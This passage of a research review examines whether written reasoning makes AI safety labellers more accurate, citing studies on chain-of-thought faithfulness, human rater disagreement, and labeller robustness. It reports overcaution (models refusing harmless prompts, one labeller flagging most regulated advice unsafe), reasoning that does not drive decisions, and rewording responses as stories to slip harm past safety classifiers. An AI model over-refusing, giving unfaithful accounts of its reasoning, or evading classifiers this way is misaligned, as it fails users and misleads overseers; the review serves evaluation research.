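In 15–34% of the chains, the model appeared to deliberate, switching at least once between arguing for refusal and arguing for an answer. The researchers generated 100 responses from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the decision. In about three quarters of cases, at least 95% of the responses generated before the switch already reached the same decision. When a switch did have an effect, it almost always moved the decision in the direction the text suggested, so the written reasoning does occasionally influence the decision in the way it appears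 to.

They also compared each model with its thinking on and off, which the LeanGuard measurements didn't do. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70–97% of prompts got the same majority decision either way. The changed decisions in the other 3–30% weren't a clear improvement. With thinking on, three of the models tended to answer more often, including when they should have refused, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more often, including when it should have answered. None of the four got better at both answering when it should and refusing when it should.

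Adding text to the chain from outside had a much larger effect. One method inserts a short safety reminder at the start of the thinking. With Olmo-3-7B-Think, this lowered the share of harmful prompts that the model answered from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised the share of harmless prompts that it refused from 21.2% to 49.1%. A model's answers can therefore depend heavily on the text in its chain, even if the text it writes itself seldom changes them. A reasoning prompt that tells a labeller to look for harm might similarly produce more correct flags and more false alarms.

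All four models were of moderate size. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

### Can a reader pick out the steps that mattered?

If only a few steps affect the outcome, a reviewer would like to know which ones. Du and colleagues tested for these steps on mathematics problems. They stopped a model after each step, let it finish from there 50 times, and measured how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as important if it clearly changed that rate by more than 10 percentage points.

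In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which had no effect. Later it wrote, in almost the same words, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Under 2% of the steps in the main test mattered. Language models asked to find these steps did poorly, with the best scoring about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of the achievable score when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% when it was right.

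The judges were models, so people might do better. But a human reviewer would read the same text, and in the geometry example it contains few clues.

Du and colleagues also tested a small Qwen model on 100 everyday moral disputes, which are closer to safety labelling than mathematics is. In each story they chose, most readers considered the author in the wrong. Without a hint, the model sided with the author in 37% of cases, and 58% of its chains contained at least one step that mattered. When the prompt suggested that the author wasn't in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time. Only 15% of its chains then contained such a step, so the hint usually settled the answer, not the written reasoning.

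### Labellers designed for checking

Islam and colleagues built ARBITER, a guard model that writes the strongest case that a prompt is safe, then the strongest case that it is unsafe, and compares the two before labelling the prompt. To create the training examples, they had the untrained model write all three parts without seeing the correct label, then added that label at the end. Where the comparison had favoured the wrong side, the example would teach the model to give a label that contradicts its reasoning. An extra training term counteracts this by pulling the comparison towards the correct side.

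That term should make the reasoning and the label agree more often, but they can agree without the reasoning influencing the label. *RFEval* (2026) sets separate requirements for agreement and influence: the reasoning must take the same side as the answer, and inserting different reasoning must change the answer. Post-hoc reasoning can easily meet the first requirement and fail the second.

The same team's later model, LR-GUARD, replaces the written arguments with 32 hidden reasoning slots. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) swapped the contents of these slots between messages. Swapping in contents from a message with the opposite label generally lowered the model's confidence in the correct label, so the hidden reasoning affects the label.

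The readable explanation can't affect the label, because LR-GUARD writes it only on request, after choosing the label. The explanation also may not describe the hidden reasoning. The researchers trained LR-GUARD to reproduce what ARBITER would have written, and they evaluated the explanations mainly by how closely they matched ARBITER's. A close match shows that LR-GUARD has learned to imitate ARBITER's arguments, but not that it used them to choose the label. LR-GUARD is faster, taking about half a second to produce a label, or 2.8 seconds with the explanation, compared with 9.8 seconds for ARBITER.

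Both models also list the words that make a prompt unsafe, which are easier for a reviewer to test. The reviewer can delete those words and run the labeller again. If the label stays the same, it didn't depend on them alone. Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER's labels depend on the phrases it cites. A labeller for responses could cite "double the dose" in the same way. But part of the harm in that reply is that it never asks which medicine the grandmother takes, and a reviewer can't test whether the label depends on that omission by deleting words.

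## How well do the labels agree with people, and do they survive changes of wording?

Models' safety labels usually match people's on clear cases, but much less often on borderline cases, where people also disagree with each other. Rewording a response can also change its label, even when the meaning stays the same. In one experiment, rewriting harmful responses as stories raised the share that one labeller missed from 12% to 36%. There is little evidence on whether written reasoning makes labels more stable.

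### Where the right answers come from

Researchers usually measure accuracy against reference labels, which come from people and are assumed to be correct. But people can apply the same rules carefully and still disagree. In the missed-tablets example, one rater might call the cautious reply safe, while another might call both replies unsafe because they think a chatbot should never advise on medicines.

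Test sets rarely show such disagreements. Typically, three to five people label each item and the researchers keep only the majority's choice. In the 37-model study described earlier, one person supplied the labels.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) kept individual ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For 350 of these conversations, 123 people in the United States each answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

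A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A labeller that always matched the expert label would therefore be only 66% accurate when scored against the crowd's majority. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares expert and crowd labels for 350 conversations and argues against treating the expert label as the truth.

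Individual raters often disagreed with the crowd too. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) estimated a kappa of only 0.32 between one DICES rater and the combined crowd label, and 0.27 on a second DICES set of 990 conversations.

The crowd's average opinion was much more stable. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) analysed 112 of the raters. The median rater's labels had a correlation of 0.51 with the average, and the average of three random raters had a correlation of 0.72 with it. When the raters were split randomly in half, the two halves' averages had a correlation of 0.95 with each other. So if a labeller disagrees with the average of 100 people, random variation among those people is unlikely to be the reason.

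### What a majority vote hides

Suppose 40% of people would call a certain reply unsafe. If three random people label it, the majority will still say "unsafe" about 35% of the time:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

With 104 raters, this would happen less than 2% of the time. If only 5% of people would call the reply unsafe, even three raters would get a different majority less than 1% of the time. A small panel is therefore reliable on clear cases, but on borderline ones the "right" answer depends heavily on who took part, and the recorded label looks the same in both cases.

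To study borderline cases, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, chose 150 prompts, mostly of intermediate harmfulness, and had 100 people in the United States rate their harmfulness from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the scale. One prompt that divided them was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

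People who had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But these and similar traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. Movva and colleagues also found that agreement with GPT-4 often varied as much among raters of the same race and gender as among raters in general, so a developer can't make a panel representative just by balancing a few demographic groups.

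The *PluriHarms* team also measured how far models' scores were from people's ratings:

| Model | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 26.3 |
| SafetyAnalyst, fitted to average ratings | 36.1 |
| WildGuard, probability | 36.4 |
| Random scores | 38.6 |
| WildGuard, yes or no | 40.3 |

WildGuard's plain labels did worse than random scores because a yes or no counts as 100 or 0, which is far from most people's view of a borderline prompt. SafetyAnalyst writes out harms and benefits first, yet its error was almost the same as the error of WildGuard's probabilities. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it gives no evidence that a detailed analysis of harms brings a labeller closer to people's views on borderline prompts.

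### Why high agreement can be misleading

Published figures for agreement between models and people vary widely. In *MME-Safety* (2026), a test of models that accept images, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 93.9% of severity labels, with a kappa of 0.90. On a balanced sample of 80 examples in *Chain of Risk* (2026), models and people gave the same 1-to-5 score to 84.7% of reasoning texts, while pairs of people did so for 80.9%. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports agreement of 62–71% overall, and below 60% for every model on self-harm. None of these figures separates labels given with reasoning from those given without it.

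The mix of easy and hard cases can explain much of such a gap. If 90% of a test set is clear, and a labeller gets 98% of the clear items right but only 60% of the borderline ones, its overall accuracy is 94.2%. Raising its borderline accuracy to 70% would be a major improvement, but it would raise overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

Advice is one area where agreement is low. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models label two groups of chatbot responses. One group covered advice in regulated fields such as finance, along with automated decisions such as hiring. The other covered violence, crime and similar harms. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of raters.

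For English responses about violence and crime, the models' safety labels matched 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. For advice and decisions, they matched 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, no better than chance. Most of the models labelled nearly all the advice safe, but Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. The researchers required a one-line explanation with each label and didn't test the models without one.

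People and models also disagree about what counts as unsafe. Movva and colleagues found 27 conversations that GPT-4 rated safe and most people rated unsafe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and received an innocuous answer. GPT-4 was stricter than people about stereotypes and about neutral replies to hateful remarks. More reasoning is unlikely to remove these disagreements, because they reflect different standards.

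### Does reasoning bring labels closer to people's?

Movva and colleagues had five models rate the DICES conversations from 1 to 5, with and without an instruction to analyse the conversation first. The table shows the correlation with the average human rating.

| Model | Rating only | Analysis first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.55 | +0.03 |
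| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.61 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.57 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

The analysis helped three models and hurt two, and the average change was close to zero. GPT-4 improved most. When the researchers reduced its ratings to "safe" or "unsafe", the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.59. That is better than the median person but worse than the average of three people. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

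Bavaresco and colleagues found no consistent benefit from chain-of-thought prompting either. Their standard prompt forbade explanations and limited answers to 25 tokens, so the models had little chance to reason under it. Against the DICES expert labels, chain of thought raised kappa from −0.11 to −0.02 for Mixtral 8x7B and lowered it from −0.13 to −0.26 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Kappas below zero mean these models agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. The prompt offered "unsure" as a third answer, and the models tended to answer "unsure" or "unsafe" rather than "safe". GPT-4o's kappa with the crowd was −0.22 in this format, but in the other study its ratings from 1 to 5 clearly correlated positively with the crowd's. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the choice of answer options seems to have mattered more than reasoning.

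### When only the style changes

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested whether labels stay the same when a response's style changes. The researchers took 100 chatbot responses, half of them labelled harmful by at least two of three people, and had another model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for all the lists and stories and 99% of the news reports, so the rewriting had hardly changed which responses were harmful.

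Four guard models and safety classifiers labelled every version. The table shows their errors on the original responses and on the stories.

| Labeller | Harmful responses missed, original | Missed, story | Safe responses flagged, original | Flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
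| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Three of the four labellers became more likely to answer "safe" when a response read like a story, whether or not it was harmful. Llama Guard 3 became slightly less likely to. Bulleted lists made all four a little more accurate, and the news style had mixed effects.

There were only 50 harmful responses, so each one counts for two percentage points. The number that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 6 to 18, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance. The number that WildGuard missed rose from 1 to 6, which could be chance. Deliberately manipulating the responses caused far more errors, and in the worst cases WildGuard missed every harmful response.

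All four labellers give a verdict without writing an analysis first, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning would help. A labeller that had to state what a response enables someone to do might pay less attention to its form, but it might equally reason that a story is only fiction. The closest evidence is Jayarao and colleagues' finding about the order of the two replies, but changing the order is simpler than changing the style.

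Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested ten rewordings of each response about advice or automated decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same safety label to different versions 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34. GPT-4o-mini did so 99% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.13 because it called almost everything safe. Some of the rewordings made the advice more confident or more cautious, which could reasonably affect its safety, so not every changed label is a mistake.

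### Empty promises of help

Some responses sound harmful but contain nothing useful. If a user asks how to steal a neighbour's puppy, a chatbot might reply, "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide", and stop there. A labeller that labels this harmful makes the chatbot look more dangerous than it is.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built *HarmMetric Eval* around such cases. For each harmful prompt, they collected four harmful responses and eight harmless ones, including a refusal, an empty promise, a repetition of the prompt and answers to unrelated questions. They counted a response as harmful only if it was unsafe, relevant to the prompt and useful for the user's goal.

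A labeller scored a full point if it rated all four harmful responses above the harmless one. A tie scored half a point for empty promises and nothing for refusals. A labeller that gave every harmful response and every empty promise the top rating would therefore score 0.5 on empty promises. The first five rows of the table give results for GPT-4o with different labelling prompts.

| Method | Refusals | Empty promises |
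|---|---|---|
| PAIR prompt | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning Eval prompt | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| StrongReject prompt | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| HarmJudge prompt | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| ROUGE-1 recall (word overlap) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

GPT-4o separated refusals from harmful responses well with every prompt, but did poorly on empty promises. The JailbreakBench prompt says that an affirmative answer without harmful content is safe, but GPT-4o still gave empty promises an average score of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the puppy example, the empty promise scored 1.0, while a response that described real methods of theft scored 0.67.

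Reasoning doesn't seem to determine how well a prompt performs. The StrongReject prompt requires an analysis of the user's intent and the quality of the answer before scoring. HarmJudge, the researchers' own prompt, allows only "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain", yet it did slightly better. HarmJudge is an edited version of the JailbreakBench prompt with clearer criteria and an added "Uncertain" option, and those changes probably account for its lead over the original. StrongReject and HarmJudge also differ in their criteria and scale, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

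ROUGE-1 recall, an old measure of how many of the words in a known harmful answer also occur in the response, did best. Empty promises are too short to contain many of those words, so this part of the test is easy for ROUGE. The method also needs a harmful answer to compare with, so it can't filter new messages on its own. Yang and colleagues instead used ROUGE scores to help train a small classifier on 300 examples. The classifier answers in one word and scored 0.97 on empty promises.

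### Labels in other languages

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the conversations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu with Google Translate. For conversations about violence and crime, alpha between the six models' safety labels was 0.60 in English and Arabic, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. This group had only 56 conversations, and translation errors may have caused some of the decline.

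The written explanations didn't prevent contradictions. In one case, Gemini labelled the Hindi version of a response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked them too. In several others, a model mentioned a safety violation in its answer about helpfulness or warnings and still gave the label "safe". Gemini was generally better at recognising what a response contained than at noticing what it left out, so it may miss harms of omission like the one in the double-dose reply.

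This study had no human labels, so it measured consistency rather than accuracy. *IndicSafe* (2026) compares GPT-4o's labels with those of 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 responses in South Asian languages. Kappa averaged 0.63 across languages. The paper attributes many disagreements to borderline cases. However, giving partial credit for near misses raised overall kappa only from 0.64 to 0.67, which is weak support for that explanation.

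Human labels can be less reliable in less common languages too. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-4o's labels against people's on 300 responses in ten languages and found a discrepancy of 4.6%. Fluent speakers labelled the widely used languages. For languages such as Swahili and Javanese, people labelled English machine translations, so they couldn't see a harm that the translation had removed. Thirty responses per language were also too few to reveal a problem in any single language.

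None of these results isolates the effect of reasoning, but the 23-language test by Jayarao and colleagues did. Reasoning helped on average but not in every language, which is a reason to test it separately in each language a product supports.

### Testing a reasoning prompt on your own data

Published results vary so much with the model, the rules and the test set that a developer has to run a test of their own:

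1. **Collect the items.** Take a random sample from real traffic and add extra borderline cases. Leave out any items used to write the prompt.
2. **Get the reference labels first.** Have at least five people apply the policy to each item without seeing the model's label or reasoning, since people tend to adopt a model's suggestions. Keep every vote.
3. **Define "borderline" in advance.** For example, it could mean any item on which at least two of the five people disagreed with the majority.
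4. **Run one model twice.** Use the same policy, examples and settings, with and without reasoning. In the second run, make sure that the model really gives only a label. If its reasoning can't be switched off, the test can only compare one way of directing the reasoning with another.
5. **Count the changes.** Treat unreadable answers as errors. Record how many errors reasoning corrects and how many it adds, separately for harmful and harmless items and for clear and borderline ones.
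6. **Use a paired test.** Use only the items on which one run is right and the other wrong.

Suppose a developer does this with 500 items:

| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right without reasoning | 402 | 18 |
| Wrong without reasoning | 30 | 50 |

Accuracy rises from 84.0% to 86.4%. Reasoning corrects 30 errors and adds 18. If it made no real difference, a changed label would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

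(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0

The result has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a value of 3.0 does not establish a gain. It corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 5.1. If the true gain is 2.4 points and labels change at the same rate, the developer would need about 1,300 items for an 80% chance of a significant result. An exact version of the test is safer when fewer than about 25 labels change.

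The separate counts may be more informative. Suppose 100 of the 500 items are borderline, and on those items reasoning corrects 20 errors and adds 6. The statistic is then 7.5, with a p-value of about 0.006. On the 400 clear items, reasoning corrects 10 errors and adds 12, which is no evidence of an effect. The developer could then use reasoning only for borderline messages. But the reference labels for those 100 items are also the most likely to change with a different panel, so it would be worth having more people label them before relying on the result.
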